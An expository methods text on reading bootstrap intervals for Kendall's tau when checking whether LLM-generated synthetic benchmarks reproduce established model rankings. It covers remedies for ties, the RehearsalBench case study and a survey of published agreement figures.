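Ferrer and colleagues distinguish between evaluating a *system*, which is a fixed trained model, and evaluating a *method*, which is the procedure that produced it. The same distinction applies to synthetic benchmarks. An interval over items is appropriate for a claim about one finished suite and the items it represents. A claim that a method of generating suites preserves rankings involves several further sources of uncertainty.

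The interval covers another run of the generator if the generator writes each item independently from the same instructions, because a second run is then just another draw of items. But many generators first list topics or choose source documents, and every item in the run depends on those choices. Suppose that differences between runs add a standard deviation of 1.5 points to the gap between two models, regardless of the number of items. With 300 items, the example's item noise of 2.2 points brings the total standard deviation to 2.7 points. With 3,000 items, the item noise falls to 0.7 points and the total to 1.7, but the bootstrap would show only the 0.7.

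**Another generator.** A different model may write other kinds of questions or make other mistakes in the answer key. The bootstrap interval doesn't cover these differences because it resamples items from one generator's suite. Comparing the taus of several generators' suites can reveal them, and Zheng and colleagues' design allows this comparison.

**Another judge or scoring rule.** The bootstrap reuses the recorded scores, so it treats them as correct. In Lit2Test, a second judge from another model family produced the same ranking as the first. The two agreed on 86% of the comparisons where the first judge's choice didn't depend on which proposal came first. Rankings were much less stable when Afolabi and Lee scored the same outputs against two formats of one answer key. When the software matched text section by section, tau between the two rankings was 0.40 with one matching method and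 0.30 with another.

Changing the prompt can change the ranking even when the items and models stay the same. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, gave five small language models the same 500 items from each of several benchmarks and varied the wording and layout of the prompts. Moving the instruction away from the text it referred to lowered accuracy by 6 to 47 percentage points on AG News, which asks for the topic of a news story, and SST-2, which asks whether a sentence from a film review is positive. Tau between the original and changed rankings was 0.6 on AG News (two of the ten model pairs reversed) and 0.2 on SST-2 (four reversed). The same change had little effect on accuracy on the two reasoning benchmarks they tested.

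A bootstrap interval over items includes most of the variation in a model's answers to the same question. Wang explains that a score's total variance is the variance between questions plus the variance between answers to the same question. If a model gives one random answer per item, the results contain both kinds of variance, so resampling items captures both. Averaging several answers per item reduces the second kind, which narrows the interval. The interval does not cover changes that affect many answers at once, such as an update to the model. It also excludes randomness in the reference answers if the researcher keeps those answers fixed.

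An interval over items does not cover models outside the panel. Results from Deutsch and colleagues and from Afolabi and Lee suggest that the uncertainty this leaves out can be larger than the noise from the items.

To evaluate a training method, Ferrer and colleagues suggest training several systems with different random starting points, bootstrapping the test data for each one, and pooling the results into a single interval that includes both sources of variation. A benchmark builder can do the same across generator runs, prompts or judges. For example, five runs with 2,000 replicates each give 10,000 taus, whose percentiles reflect differences between runs as well as between items. Five runs are still a small sample, however many replicates each one has, so the builder should also report the five separate taus.

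## How should the interval around tau be read?

A 95% interval around tau is often lopsided, and sometimes the observed tau is at one end of it, so the usual reading of an estimate with a margin of error on each side can mislead. When some models are nearly tied, the interval can also miss the true value far more than 5% of the time. Both problems arise because tau depends only on order, and a tiny change in two close scores can reverse their order.

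### Why resampling tends to lower a high tau

A suite's scores already contain noise because the suite is one draw of items, and resampling adds the same amount of noise again. Suppose the true gap between two models is D, and the gap measured on the suite varies around D with a standard deviation of s, its standard error. The gap in a bootstrap replicate varies around the suite's gap with the same standard deviation, so it varies around D with a standard deviation of √2 × s.

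If a suite orders the pair correctly with probability Φ(z), where z = D/s, a bootstrap replicate orders it correctly with average probability Φ(z/√2). For the earlier pair of models two points apart on 300 items, the probability falls from 0.81 to 0.74, and the pair's average contribution to tau with the true order falls from 0.63 to 0.47.

The table below shows the effect on a whole panel. It uses the ten evenly spaced models from the discussion of the chance ceiling, with a standard error of 2 points for every gap, and two suites that measure the same thing.

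| Space between neighbours | Average tau between the suites | Average tau when both suites are resampled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| 1 point | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| 2 points | 0.88 | 0.79 |

With unlimited items, both suites would rank these models identically and tau would be 1. But when adjacent models score one point apart, the bootstrap replicates hardly ever reach 1, so the interval excludes it. An interval that excludes 1 is therefore not evidence that the two suites measure different things.

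Resampling can also raise tau. If the researcher keeps the reference ranking fixed, the average tau over the replicates is

average over pairs of c × (2q − 1),

where c is 1 for a concordant pair and −1 for a discordant one, and q is the share of replicates that keep the pair in the order it had on the synthetic suite. Every pair's contribution moves from 1 or −1 towards zero, and close pairs move furthest. Concordant near ties pull tau down, while discordant near ties pull it up.

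In the six-model example, the two discordant near ties had the larger effect, so the replicates averaged 0.76, above the observed 0.73. If the reference had ordered those two pairs the same way as the synthetic suite, tau would be 1 and the replicates would average 0.85, even with the same synthetic scores. No replicate can exceed 1, so the whole interval would then lie at or below the observed value.

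The observed value can fall outside its bootstrap interval. König, Stern and Tol (2022), in *Confidence Intervals for Recursive Journal Impact Factors*, ranked 319 economics journals by citations and resampled the articles. Five transport journals ranked higher in the real data than the top of their intervals. These journals tend to cite one another, and their most cited article had 31 citations, 29 of them from the same five journals. Many replicates leave that article out, which probably explains the result. A few influential items in a benchmark could likewise put the observed tau outside its interval.

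### Why more items do not help with tied models

If two models are equally good, each has an even chance of leading on a new suite. On any one suite, though, one of them usually leads by luck, and the bootstrap replicates are centred on that lead as if it were real. If the lead is one standard error, 84% of replicates keep the same model ahead. In half of all suites, at least 75% of replicates do, and in one suite in ten, at least 95% do.

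Quadrupling the number of items halves both the typical lucky lead and the standard error, so these percentages stay the same. Hall and Miller (2009), in *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking*, proved more generally that when there are ties, the bootstrap's probabilities for each rank keep varying from sample to sample, however large the samples become. The bootstrap still correctly identifies which ranks are possible.

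They illustrate the error with five tied competitors. If one competitor's score happens to be one standard error too high and the other four scores are exactly right, its average rank over the bootstrap replicates is 1.95 instead of 3. The bootstrap also understates the uncertainty in that competitor's rank, giving a variance of 1.4 instead of 2.

The problem grows with the number of tied competitors. Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020), in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods*, consider a case where all competitors are equal, so they all share first place. A one-sided 95% interval for a competitor's rank includes first place only if the competitor comes first in at least 5% of replicates. This rarely happens in a large field, because some rival nearly always has a lead by chance. The probability that the interval includes the true rank tends to zero as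 the field grows.

Similarly, a perfect replica of a reference benchmark has the highest possible true tau, so noise can only push the bootstrap replicates below it.

### Remedies for ties and near ties

Hall and Miller suggest drawing fewer items in each replicate than the suite contains, a method called the *m-out-of-n bootstrap*. Drawing 75 items from a suite of 300 doubles the resampling noise. A lead of one standard error that arose by chance then appears in 69% of replicates instead of 84%, which is closer to the correct 50%.

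In a ranking of 75 secondary schools in New South Wales by the share of final exams that earned a credit, ordinary bootstrap intervals were more than 14 places wide on average. When each bootstrap sample drew only 35.5% as many exam results as each school had, the intervals were 58% longer, and the widest covered 81% of the possible ranks.

This remedy is better suited to questions about one school's rank than to questions about tau. In the earlier example, a suite of 300 items correctly orders two models four points apart 96% of the time. Ordinary replicates do so 90% of the time on average, and replicates of 75 items only 79%. Smaller draws would therefore lower a high tau further. The method also requires choosing m. Hall and Miller propose estimating it from the observed gaps, but concede that one constant in their formula is arbitrary.

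Xie, Singh and Zhang (2009), in *Confidence Intervals for Population Ranks in the Presence of Ties*, smooth the ranks instead. An ordinary rank counts how many rivals score higher, so each rival adds either 0 or 1. In a smoothed rank, a rival with nearly the same score adds a fraction close to one half. The *bandwidth* sets how close the two scores must be for this to happen.

We could smooth tau in the same way. If the bandwidth for each pair is the standard error of the gap on the synthetic suite, a one-point lead in the six-model example would count as 0.34 of a concordant or discordant pair instead of a whole one. The smoothed tau would then equal the average of the ordinary bootstrap taus, 0.76. That average is a reasonable measure of how well the suite reproduces clear differences, but not an estimate of ordinary tau.

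Mogstad and colleagues compute intervals for the gaps between scores instead of resampling ranks. The bootstrap works well for these gaps, even at ties. They then work out which ranks are compatible with the intervals.

1. Compute the gap between every pair of models and its standard error.
2. In each replicate, find how far each gap has moved from its value on the suite, in standard errors, and record the largest movement.
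3. Take the 95th percentile of these largest movements as a multiplier.
4. Give each gap an interval of plus or minus the multiplier times its standard error.
5. Treat a pair as settled only if its interval excludes zero.

The multiplier is larger than the usual 1.96 because all the intervals must contain their true values at once. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models that are definitely better than it. Its worst possible rank is the total number of models minus the number that are definitely worse.

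The method can show that a ranking contains very little information. Mogstad and colleagues applied it to 397 neighbourhoods in and around Seattle, where an experiment had helped poor families move to areas whose estimated upward mobility for children was in the top third. They found that all but two of the neighbourhoods could have belonged in the top third.

The width of the interval depends heavily on the choice of remedy. In König and colleagues' ranking of 319 journals, the average interval was 53 places wide with the ordinary bootstrap, 98 with smoothed ranks and 193 with intervals for the gaps. The smoothed intervals widened to 183 places when the bandwidth was set to the standard error of the gap. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* came first in every replicate. König and colleagues warn that the ordinary intervals are too narrow and the gap-based ones may be too wide.

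*csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) describes a package for the gap method that needs only the scores and their estimated variances and covariances. The covariances account for the failures that models share.

The general method guarantees coverage only for large samples. *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (2024) gives a version for polls that holds at any sample size. It compares two parties using only the respondents who chose one or the other. A similar test works for items marked right or wrong. In the six-model example, B and C had different results on 45 items, and C solved 24 of them. If the models were equally good, C would solve at least 24 about 38% of the time, so its lead is weak evidence that it is the better model. A researcher who tests many pairs this way must also correct for the number of tests.

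### Which pairs has the suite settled?

The intervals for gaps also give cautious limits on tau. Tau would be lowest if every unsettled pair were discordant and highest if every unsettled pair were concordant. In the six-model example, the multiplier is about 2.85 and the standard error of a gap is 2.2 points, so the synthetic suite settles a pair only if the gap is more than about 6.4 points. Six of the 15 pairs have gaps that large, namely A and D and the five pairs that include F. If we treat the reference order as exact, all six are concordant, and the limits on tau are (6 − 9)/15, or −0.20, and 1.

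These limits are too wide to be very useful, partly because they allow combinations of reversals that no single ranking could contain. The list of settled pairs is more informative, and it includes neither of the two reversals, B with C and D with E. D led E by eight points on the reference and trails by one on the synthetic suite, which is a large change, but the suite has too few items to show that E would stay ahead.

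A suite with a high tau and a few statistically insignificant reversals can still be sound. *Overview of EIREX 2010*, which compared rankings of search systems under different sets of relevance judgments, found that no reversal between two systems was statistically significant.

Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, build this distinction into the test. Their program keeps giving items to models until it has ordered every pair of neighbouring models with 95% confidence or runs out of budget. It can report pairs it couldn't separate as ties. In trials on groups of four models, it used 2% of the items and reached a tau of 0.75 with the full ranking. Without ties, a tau of 0.75 would mean that about one pair in eight was in the wrong order. Yet 99% of the program's confident predictions were correct, so nearly all the errors were in pairs it had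 marked as uncertain.

### RehearsalBench's interval from 0.50 to 0.92

*RehearsalBench*, published in November 2026, is a good case for practising these ideas because it reports an interval, the criteria for judging it and reasons the interval might be too narrow. It uses Spearman's rho, which behaves much like tau here.

The benchmark simulates the call centres of 14 invented banks, using statistics from real call records. Language models forecast the effects of specified changes, such as introducing an AI voice agent or cutting two staff. For each effect, they give a best estimate and a range that should contain the result 80% of the time. The score penalizes wide ranges and ranges that miss the result.

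The models then made the same kind of forecast for 33 changes at real organizations. Sixteen involved software teams adopting AI coding tools, nine involved government contact centres, six were randomized workplace trials and two took place at a US bank. The researchers disguised the organizations and dropped 29 combinations of model and change where the model seemed to already have information about the outcome.

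Before running the benchmark, they set five criteria for concluding that the two rankings of 12 models agree.

| Criterion | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rho | At least 0.6 | 0.92 |
| Lower end of the 95% interval | Above 0 | 0.50 |
| Lowest rho after removing one source of changes | At least 0.4 | 0.73 |
| Lowest rho after removing one model | At least 0.4 | 0.90 |
| Test of whether the models differ on the real changes | p below 0.2 | p = 0.07 |

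The comparison met all five. However, they settled on the final set of 33 changes only after seeing the benchmark results. At that point they also added a check that excluded every change whose source a model had recognized, and rho in that check was 0.83.

The interval, from 0.50 to 0.92, comes from resampling the real changes 2,000 times. Its upper end equals the observed rho because resampling could lower such a high correlation much more easily than raise it. The correlation between the two true rankings could still be higher than 0.92. Reflecting the interval around the observed value, a standard correction for lopsided bootstrap intervals, doesn't work here because it gives a range of 0.92 to 1.34, and a correlation can't exceed 1.

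The lower end of the interval reflects how much rho depends on a few changes. Removing the two changes at the US bank lowers rho to 0.73, and about one bootstrap replicate in eight would omit both by chance.

The interval understates the uncertainty because the researchers held the benchmark ranking fixed. That ranking comes from only 14 simulated banks, and three of the 12 models were run only once at each bank. Resampling the banks as well would probably have widened the interval.

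The fifth criterion is the weakest. A p-value of 0.07 means that if the 12 models were equally good at forecasting real changes, differences at least as large as those observed would appear 7% of the time. The threshold of 0.2 would pass one in five panels of equally good forecasters. If the test behaves like an ordinary analysis of variance, a p-value of 0.07 implies that the real-change scores have a reliability of about 0.4. Even a perfect benchmark would then correlate with them at only about 0.64 on average. This calculation is rough, but it suggests that the observed value of 0.92 is partly due to luck.

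The criteria also set a minimum of 0.6 for rho but only 0 for the lower end of its interval. If the researchers had required the lower end to reach 0.6, the comparison would have failed. The results are good evidence that the two rankings are related, but how closely they agree is still uncertain. Part of the agreement may come from how well models judge their own uncertainty, since the share of outcomes that fell inside a model's ranges was also strongly correlated across the two settings (rho of 0.78).

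### Deciding whether a suite preserves the ranking

A lower end above zero excludes only the possibility that the rankings are unrelated. This is weak evidence that a synthetic benchmark preserves rankings, because the average tau between Zhang and colleagues' 24 established benchmarks was already 0.52. A synthetic mathematics suite with an interval from 0.35 to 0.65 might agree with its reference no better than a history test does, even though the interval excludes zero.

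A claim that a suite preserves rankings needs a margin, the largest loss of agreement the builder will accept. The builder should measure this loss from the chance ceiling rather than from 1. A margin of 0.10 allows the suite to reverse an extra 5% of the pairs, beyond those reversed by chance, or about two of the 45 pairs in a panel of ten models. With six models, one extra reversal lowers tau by 0.13, so the same margin allows none. The builder has to choose the margin before computing tau, because afterwards it is easy to justify whatever margin the suite meets.

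Comparing the bootstrap interval directly with the ceiling is biased against the suite, because resampling lowers tau in the replicates but not the ceiling. In the panel with one-point spacing, the ceiling is 0.68, but the bootstrap replicates for a perfect replica average 0.55. A fairer method treats part of the reference as if it were another synthetic suite. Suppose the reference has 1,000 items and the synthetic suite has 300.

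1. Split the reference at random into 700 items that supply the reference ranking and 300 that act as a stand-in for a perfect suite.
2. Resample the 700 items, the stand-in and the synthetic suite separately.
3. Compute tau with the reference ranking for the stand-in and for the synthetic suite.
4. Subtract the synthetic suite's tau from the stand-in's, and call the difference the *shortfall*.
5. Repeat the resampling many times and take the interval for the shortfall.

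If the synthetic suite is a perfect replica, resampling lowers both taus by about the same amount, so the bias largely cancels. The stand-in may itself be a lucky or unlucky draw, so the builder should also try other splits. The possible results with a margin of 0.10 are as follows.

| Interval for the shortfall | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −0.06 to 0.07 | The suite preserves the ranking within the margin |
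| 0.02 to 0.08 | Agreement is lower than the ceiling, but within the margin |
| −0.05 to 0.30 | The question is still open |
| 0.15 to 0.35 | The suite loses more agreement than the builder accepts |

The third result is inconclusive because its interval includes both zero and a loss three times the margin. It is easy to misreport as a success because the interval includes zero. If builders could claim preservation whenever they failed to find a difference, they could succeed most easily by writing very few items. A builder can check for the risk of an inconclusive result before generating any items by running the procedure with a second stand-in from the reference in place of the synthetic suite. If even that gives a wide interval, the planned suite is too short for this panel, or the models are too close together.

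When only an ordinary interval for tau is available, an upper end well below the ceiling points to a real difference between the suites, but one slightly below it may be due to the resampling bias. Even a clear difference doesn't show which suite's ranking is wrong.

A narrow interval at 1 also needs careful reading. Suppose six models are each 12 points from the next, and the standard error of a gap is 2.2 points. Nearly every replicate then has the same order, and the interval runs from 1 to 1. This shows that the suite can separate models 12 points apart, but not whether it can separate models two points apart.

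Such an interval also does not account for the small number of models. An unrelated suite has a 1 in 24 chance of ranking four models in the reference order. If it did so and the models' scores were far apart, resampling the items would again give an interval from 1 to 1.

### Comparing two generators

Checking whether the intervals around two generators' taus overlap isn't a good test of which generator preserves a ranking better. Suppose the taus are 0.85 and 0.70, each with an interval of plus or minus 0.10. The intervals overlap between 0.75 and 0.80, but if the errors are independent, the difference of 0.15 has an interval of plus or minus only 0.14, which excludes zero.

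A better method is to bootstrap the difference between the two taus. Each replicate resamples the two synthetic suites separately and the reference once, computes both taus against that same reference, and subtracts them. An unlucky reference draw tends to lower both taus, so subtracting removes much of this shared error. If both generators wrote questions from the same passages, each replicate should also resample the passages once and use that draw for both suites.

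Overlap can also mislead in the other direction, by making poor agreement look acceptable. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) compares an AI judge of voice recordings with three human raters. It treats the judge as on a par with a human rater when the interval for the judge's correlation with the humans overlaps the interval for the humans' correlation with one another, which was the case for seven of eight qualities. For the handling of accents and dialects, the humans' correlation was only 0.08 (interval −0.01 to 0.29), and the judge's interval was −0.12 to 0.17. These intervals overlap, but neither shows clear agreement. For audio clarity, the humans' interval was 0.34 to 0.58 and the judge's was 0.00 to 0.30, so the difference is fairly clear.

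Deutsch and colleagues describe a permutation test, an alternative to the bootstrap, for deciding which of two automatic scores agrees better with human judgments. To apply it to benchmarks, the researcher puts the two suites' scores on a common scale, then swaps some models' scores between the suites at random and recomputes the difference in tau. If the generators are equally good, the observed difference should be typical of the differences after swapping. With six models there are only 64 possible sets of swaps, so a small panel limits how strong the evidence can be.

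In a simulation, a version of this test that swaps the two metrics' scores on individual summaries detected real differences more often than the equivalent bootstrap test. It requires both metrics to score the same articles, so it would suit a comparison of two generators only if their items came in matched pairs. When Deutsch and colleagues applied their tests to published summarization metrics, only QAEval and BERTScore were significantly better than the older ROUGE, and only in some settings.

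Choosing the best of several generators introduces another bias. If six generators are equally good and their taus vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.08, the highest tau will exceed the average by about 0.10 through luck. An interval computed only for the winner doesn't account for this selection, so the builder should generate a new suite with the winning generator and recompute tau on it.

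## How well have synthetic benchmarks reproduced established rankings?

In published comparisons, agreement between synthetic and established benchmarks ranges from identical rankings to almost none. Language models wrote the synthetic items in the comparisons below. Few of the papers report tau, so we must convert their coefficients before comparing them. When two rankings have no ties, the number of discordant pairs is at most half the sum of the squared rank differences, so a published Spearman's rho sets a lower limit on tau.

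### Exam questions

*YourBench* used a few Wikipedia pages per subject to generate multiple-choice questions in seven MMLU subjects, then tested eight models from 2023 and 2024 on both the generated and the original questions. The two sets of questions ranked the models identically by average score over the seven subjects (rho = 1.00). But across all 56 combinations of model and subject, rho between the original and generated scores was only 0.30.

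Some subjects became much harder and others became easier, which explains the lower figure better than the paper's suggestion of noise and variation in individual subjects. The eight models averaged 83% on MMLU's social science questions but 48% on the generated ones, while in virology their average rose from 51% to 58%. The correlation over all 56 combinations also compares one model's virology score with another's social science score, so it falls when a whole subject changes in difficulty. Within a subject, the models kept most of their order, with a tau, calculated from the published scores, of 0.74 in astronomy, 0.79 in social science, 0.81 in virology and 0.86 in world religions.

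The perfect match between the averages is partly luck. On the generated questions, Qwen1 72B led Qwen2.5 7B by 0.2 points and Llama 3 8B led Llama 2 70B by 0.4, but the standard error of each average was about 1 point. If the gaps have a similar standard error, resampling the generated questions would keep both pairs in order only about 40% of the time. Most of this noise comes from astronomy, which had only 71 generated questions, judging by its standard errors, while world religions had more than 1,800. The averages printed in the paper put Qwen2.5 7B ahead of Qwen1 72B on the generated questions, which would lower tau to 0.93, but they don't match the subject scores printed beside them.

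Majurski and Matuszek also averaged scores before ranking the models. They took 100 passages from each of six question-answering datasets and had five language models write new questions about them. They then compared the model rankings on these questions with the rankings on the datasets' existing questions about the same passages. Rho was 0.97 for multiple-choice questions and 0.92 for open-ended ones. These coefficients are consistent with panels of 15 and 14 models, respectively. With 15 models, a rho of 0.97 allows at most nine discordant pairs out of 105, so tau was at least 0.83.

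They also report a Pearson correlation of 0.75 for the multiple-choice questions. The Pearson correlation has one point for each combination of model and dataset, while rho has one point for each model after averaging. As in *YourBench*, part of the difference between the two coefficients may come from whole datasets becoming easier or harder. The difference therefore doesn't by itself show that the generated questions preserved the order of the models much better than their scores.

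The reference ranking also depended on a language model. Llama 4 Maverick rewrote most of the existing questions so that they made sense without the passage, and it wrote wrong answers for the multiple-choice versions. When two other models did the rewriting, rho was 0.94 and 0.98, so the choice of rewriter made little difference.

BenchMaker, the system in *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2025), generates questions from a short description of the ability to be tested, without any source documents. GPT-4o mini wrote 500 questions for each of 21 descriptions. Seven descriptions matched the parts of MATH (competition problems), 13 matched parts of MMLU-Pro, and one matched HellaSwag (common sense). Across 12 models, the Pearson correlation with the human-made benchmark was 0.94 for MATH, 0.97 for MMLU-Pro and 0.96 for HellaSwag. The average rho was 0.97, so the average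 tau was at least 0.85.

These figures may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers developed BenchMaker by fixing weaknesses they found on the same three benchmarks. In a later version of the paper, Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2026) report a Pearson correlation of 0.969 with MMLU-Pro across 21 models. If the scores were roughly normal, this would correspond to a tau of about 0.84. The result held on a larger panel of models, but MMLU-Pro was one of the benchmarks used in the first version.

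### Classifying and labelling text

Maheshwari and colleagues tested narrower language tasks, using the same six models to generate the test items and to answer them. They gave each model a few real examples and had it generate new ones in the same style.

Their best results were in intent detection, working out what a user wants from a short request. They averaged each model's score over the suites from all six generators and compared the resulting ranking with the one on real data. Rho was 0.94 on both SNIPS, which has seven kinds of request, and ATIS, which has 17 and concerns flights. With six models, a rho of 0.94 means exactly one pair of adjacent models swapped places, so tau was 0.87.

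Agreement was lower in entity recognition, where a model finds names in a text and labels each one, for example as a politician or a party. The table below gives rho for three ways of scoring the same answers.

| What counts as correct | Literature texts | Politics texts |
|---|---|---|
| The exact words of the name | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Part of the name | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| The type of entity | 0.77 | 0.94 |

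Maheshwari and colleagues attribute the weaker results to task complexity. That can't be the whole explanation, because on the politics texts rho was 0.20 with one scoring rule and 0.94 with another, although the texts and the models' answers were the same.

In a third task, the models rated how similar two sentences were, and rho was between 0.83 and 0.94.

Six models are too few to interpret the middling values. A random order would reach a rho of at least 0.77 about 5% of the time, and at least 0.60 about 12% of the time. The two values of 0.94 for intent detection are unlikely to be luck, since a random order would score that high less than 1% of the time. But the study is too small to distinguish a moderately good entity-recognition suite from a poor one.

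### Open-ended requests

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-shot Benchmarking*, imitated the requests people make of chatbots. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 500 requests in each of four languages, from prompts with a randomly chosen topic, difficulty, style, length and supposed writer. Claude then scored every model's responses from 1 to 6. The reference ranking was Chatbot Arena's, which is based on human votes.

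Pombal and colleagues report the share of concordant pairs, which the table below converts to tau. The column for real requests uses 500 challenging requests that people typed into Chatbot Arena, translated where necessary, with the models' answers scored by the same judge. The last two columns combine standard benchmarks such as MMLU-Pro, the first by averaging each model's scores and the second by averaging its ranks.

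| Language | Models | Synthetic requests | Real requests | Standard benchmarks (scores) | Standard benchmarks (ranks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Chinese | 22 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| French | 12 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Korean | 13 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.64 |

The real requests give a useful estimate of how well this judge can do with good items. In English, replacing them with synthetic requests lowered tau by 0.10, which means 11 more of the 231 model pairs disagreed with the reference ranking. The loss was larger in Chinese and Korean, but in French the synthetic requests did slightly better, by one pair out of 66. The real requests had an advantage because they came from the site that supplied the reference ranking. About half of them were about coding, while the synthetic suite contained no coding requests.

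The results are less favourable to the synthetic suites than the paper's summary, which describes them as often better than standard benchmarks. In English, the synthetic suite ordered seven more pairs of models correctly than averaging the standard benchmarks' scores did, but seven fewer than averaging their ranks. The synthetic suites clearly beat both methods only in French and Korean, where the panels were smaller.

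The paper also lists each model's rank. Athene-V2 came first in both English rankings, but Llama 3.1 70B fell from second in Chatbot Arena to ninth on the synthetic requests. Tau was 0.49 among the top 11 models in the reference ranking, where 14 of the 55 pairs were discordant, and 0.60 among the bottom 11. Overall tau was higher, at 0.71, because the suite rarely ranked a model from the bottom half above one from the top half.

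We can also use the ranks to estimate how much tau depends on which models are in the panel. Leaving out each model in turn, a method called the *jackknife*, gives a standard error of about 0.07. The approximate 95% interval for models of this kind is therefore 0.57 to 0.86, with the requests held fixed.

Pombal and colleagues tried two other tasks. For requests about images, the synthetic ranking of 12 models had a tau of 0.73 with Chatbot Arena's. For translation, they compared against a yearly competition in which professional translators judge the entries. Across 11 language pairs, the synthetic suites agreed with the competition on 79% of the 143 comparisons between systems, for a tau of 0.58. Four automatic translation scores, applied to the competition's own texts, had taus of 0.62 to 0.66.

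The results for single language pairs aren't very informative. The synthetic suite ranked all the English-to-Icelandic systems correctly, but there were only four. Tau was about 0.24 for the seven English-to-German systems.

### Search queries

In *Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation* (2024), Rahmani, Craswell and colleagues first replaced the queries in a search-engine test and then the experts' relevance judgments. Two language models, GPT-4 and the much smaller T5, each read a passage and wrote a query that the passage would answer. The researchers then used 31 of these queries and 51 real ones to rank the 31 systems in a 2023 TREC evaluation.

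With expert judgments for both sets of queries, tau was 0.82, so the two rankings disagreed on 43 of the 465 pairs of systems. When GPT-4 judged the documents for the synthetic queries, tau rose to 0.86. The improvement is about ten pairs and comes from only 31 queries, so it doesn't show that GPT-4 is a better judge than the experts. GPT-4 and the experts often disagreed about individual documents. Their agreement on the synthetic queries was 0.26, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

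Treating the passage that inspired each query as its only relevant document removes the need for further judgments, but it failed to reproduce the real ranking. Tau was only 0.16, which is hardly better than chance, since tau for a random order of 31 systems has a standard deviation of 0.13. The queries were the same as before, and only the relevance judgments had changed.

Rahmani and colleagues describe the version with GPT-4 judgments as fully synthetic, but experts kept only 31 of the 97 generated queries. They removed those that looked unreasonable or had too few or too many relevant documents. The result therefore applies to queries that experts have selected, and a builder who skips this step may get a lower tau.

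They also checked whether the synthetic queries favoured systems built on the language models that had written them. They divided the systems into those that used GPT, T5, both or neither, and plotted their scores on the real and synthetic queries. Nearly all the systems scored higher on the synthetic queries, and neither GPT systems nor T5 systems gained noticeably more than the rest. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a visual check of one test collection, and the researchers ask for further experiments. An advantage too small to see in such a plot could still change the order of two systems with close scores.

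### Answers based on retrieved documents

Many company chatbots use *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which software finds relevant passages and a language model writes an answer from them. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) tested whether synthetic questions could help a builder choose between versions of a RAG system. GPT-4o wrote 100 questions and answers for each of four document collections. Two were public and drew on Wikipedia, and two came from the software company Pega. Each collection also had 94 to 100 questions written by people.

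The first experiment varied the retrieval settings and kept the language model fixed. Three versions of the system received up to one, five or ten passages, and a fourth received ten even if some matched the question poorly. Agreement between the rankings from synthetic and human questions was mostly moderate to high. Average tau over the four collections was 0.84 for rankings by BLEU, which counts words and phrases shared with a reference answer, and 0.67 for rankings by two other measures of similarity to the reference answer.

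These comparisons were fairly easy, because systems that received more passages usually did better on both sets of questions. If both sets ranked the systems by number of passages but ordered the two ten-passage versions at random, average tau would still be 0.83. A high tau here may therefore show only that scores on the synthetic questions reflect the benefit of more passages.

Van Elburg and colleagues ranked the systems by how well they placed useful passages near the top of the results. On this measure, the rankings from synthetic questions barely agreed with those from people's questions, with an average tau of 0.08. The first passage was usually enough to answer a synthetic question, while people's questions often required several.

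In the second experiment, the researchers kept the retrieval settings fixed and compared five language models, or four for one of the collections. The rankings from the two sets of questions often disagreed, and several values of tau were low or negative. The researchers suggest that the two sets tested different tasks, and that the synthetic questions may have favoured certain models' style.

Another possibility is that the ranking on the human questions was unstable. With only about 100 questions and five models, some of which may have been nearly tied, two sets of human questions might also have produced different rankings. A split-half check of the human questions would help settle this. The researchers did no significance tests because they had so few models.

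### The results on one scale

The table below gathers the main results. Where a paper doesn't report tau, the last column gives a converted value or a lower limit.

| Study and task | Generator | Reference | Models or systems | Synthetic items | Reported agreement | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *YourBench*, average of seven subjects | Language models with Wikipedia pages | MMLU | 8 | About 5,600 | Rho 1.00 | 1.00 |
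| Majurski and Matuszek, multiple choice | Five language models | Existing questions on the same passages | 15 (inferred) | Questions on 600 passages | Rho 0.97 | At least 0.83 |
| Yuan and colleagues, three exams | GPT-4o mini | MATH, MMLU-Pro, HellaSwag | 12 | 500 per description | Average rho 0.97 | At least 0.85 on average |
| Maheshwari and colleagues, intent detection | Six language models | SNIPS, ATIS | 6 | 200 per dataset | Rho 0.94 on both | 0.87 |
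| Maheshwari and colleagues, entity recognition | Six language models | Literature and politics texts | 6 | 200 per dataset | Rho 0.20 to 0.94 | Unclear |
| Pombal and colleagues, chatbot requests | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Chatbot Arena | 12 to 22 | 500 per language | 84% to 86% of pairs | 0.67 to 0.71 |
| Pombal and colleagues, translation | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Professional judgments | 4 to 7 per language pair | 500 per language pair | 79% of pairs | 0.58 |
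| Rahmani and colleagues, expert judgments | GPT-4 and T5 | Real queries | 31 | 31 | Tau 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Rahmani and colleagues, GPT-4 judgments | GPT-4 and T5 | Real queries | 31 | 31 | Tau 0.86 | 0.86 |
| van Elburg and colleagues, retrieval settings | GPT-4o | Human questions | 4 | 100 per collection | Average tau 0.08 to 0.84 | 0.08 to 0.84 |
| van Elburg and colleagues, language models | GPT-4o | Human questions | 4 or 5 | 100 per collection | Often low, sometimes negative | Often low |

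None of these coefficients comes with an interval, and *RehearsalBench*'s wide one shows how uncertain a high value can be.

Rahmani and colleagues have the strongest evidence that a synthetic suite can preserve a broad ranking, because they compared 31 systems. However, they used few queries. They also don't report how closely two sets of real queries would agree, so we can't tell whether their agreement of 0.82 is below the limit set by sampling noise or close to it.

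Pombal and colleagues' English and Chinese results each come from 22 models and 500 requests, enough to conclude that agreement is good but clearly imperfect. The comparison with real requests strengthens this conclusion because the same judge scored both suites.

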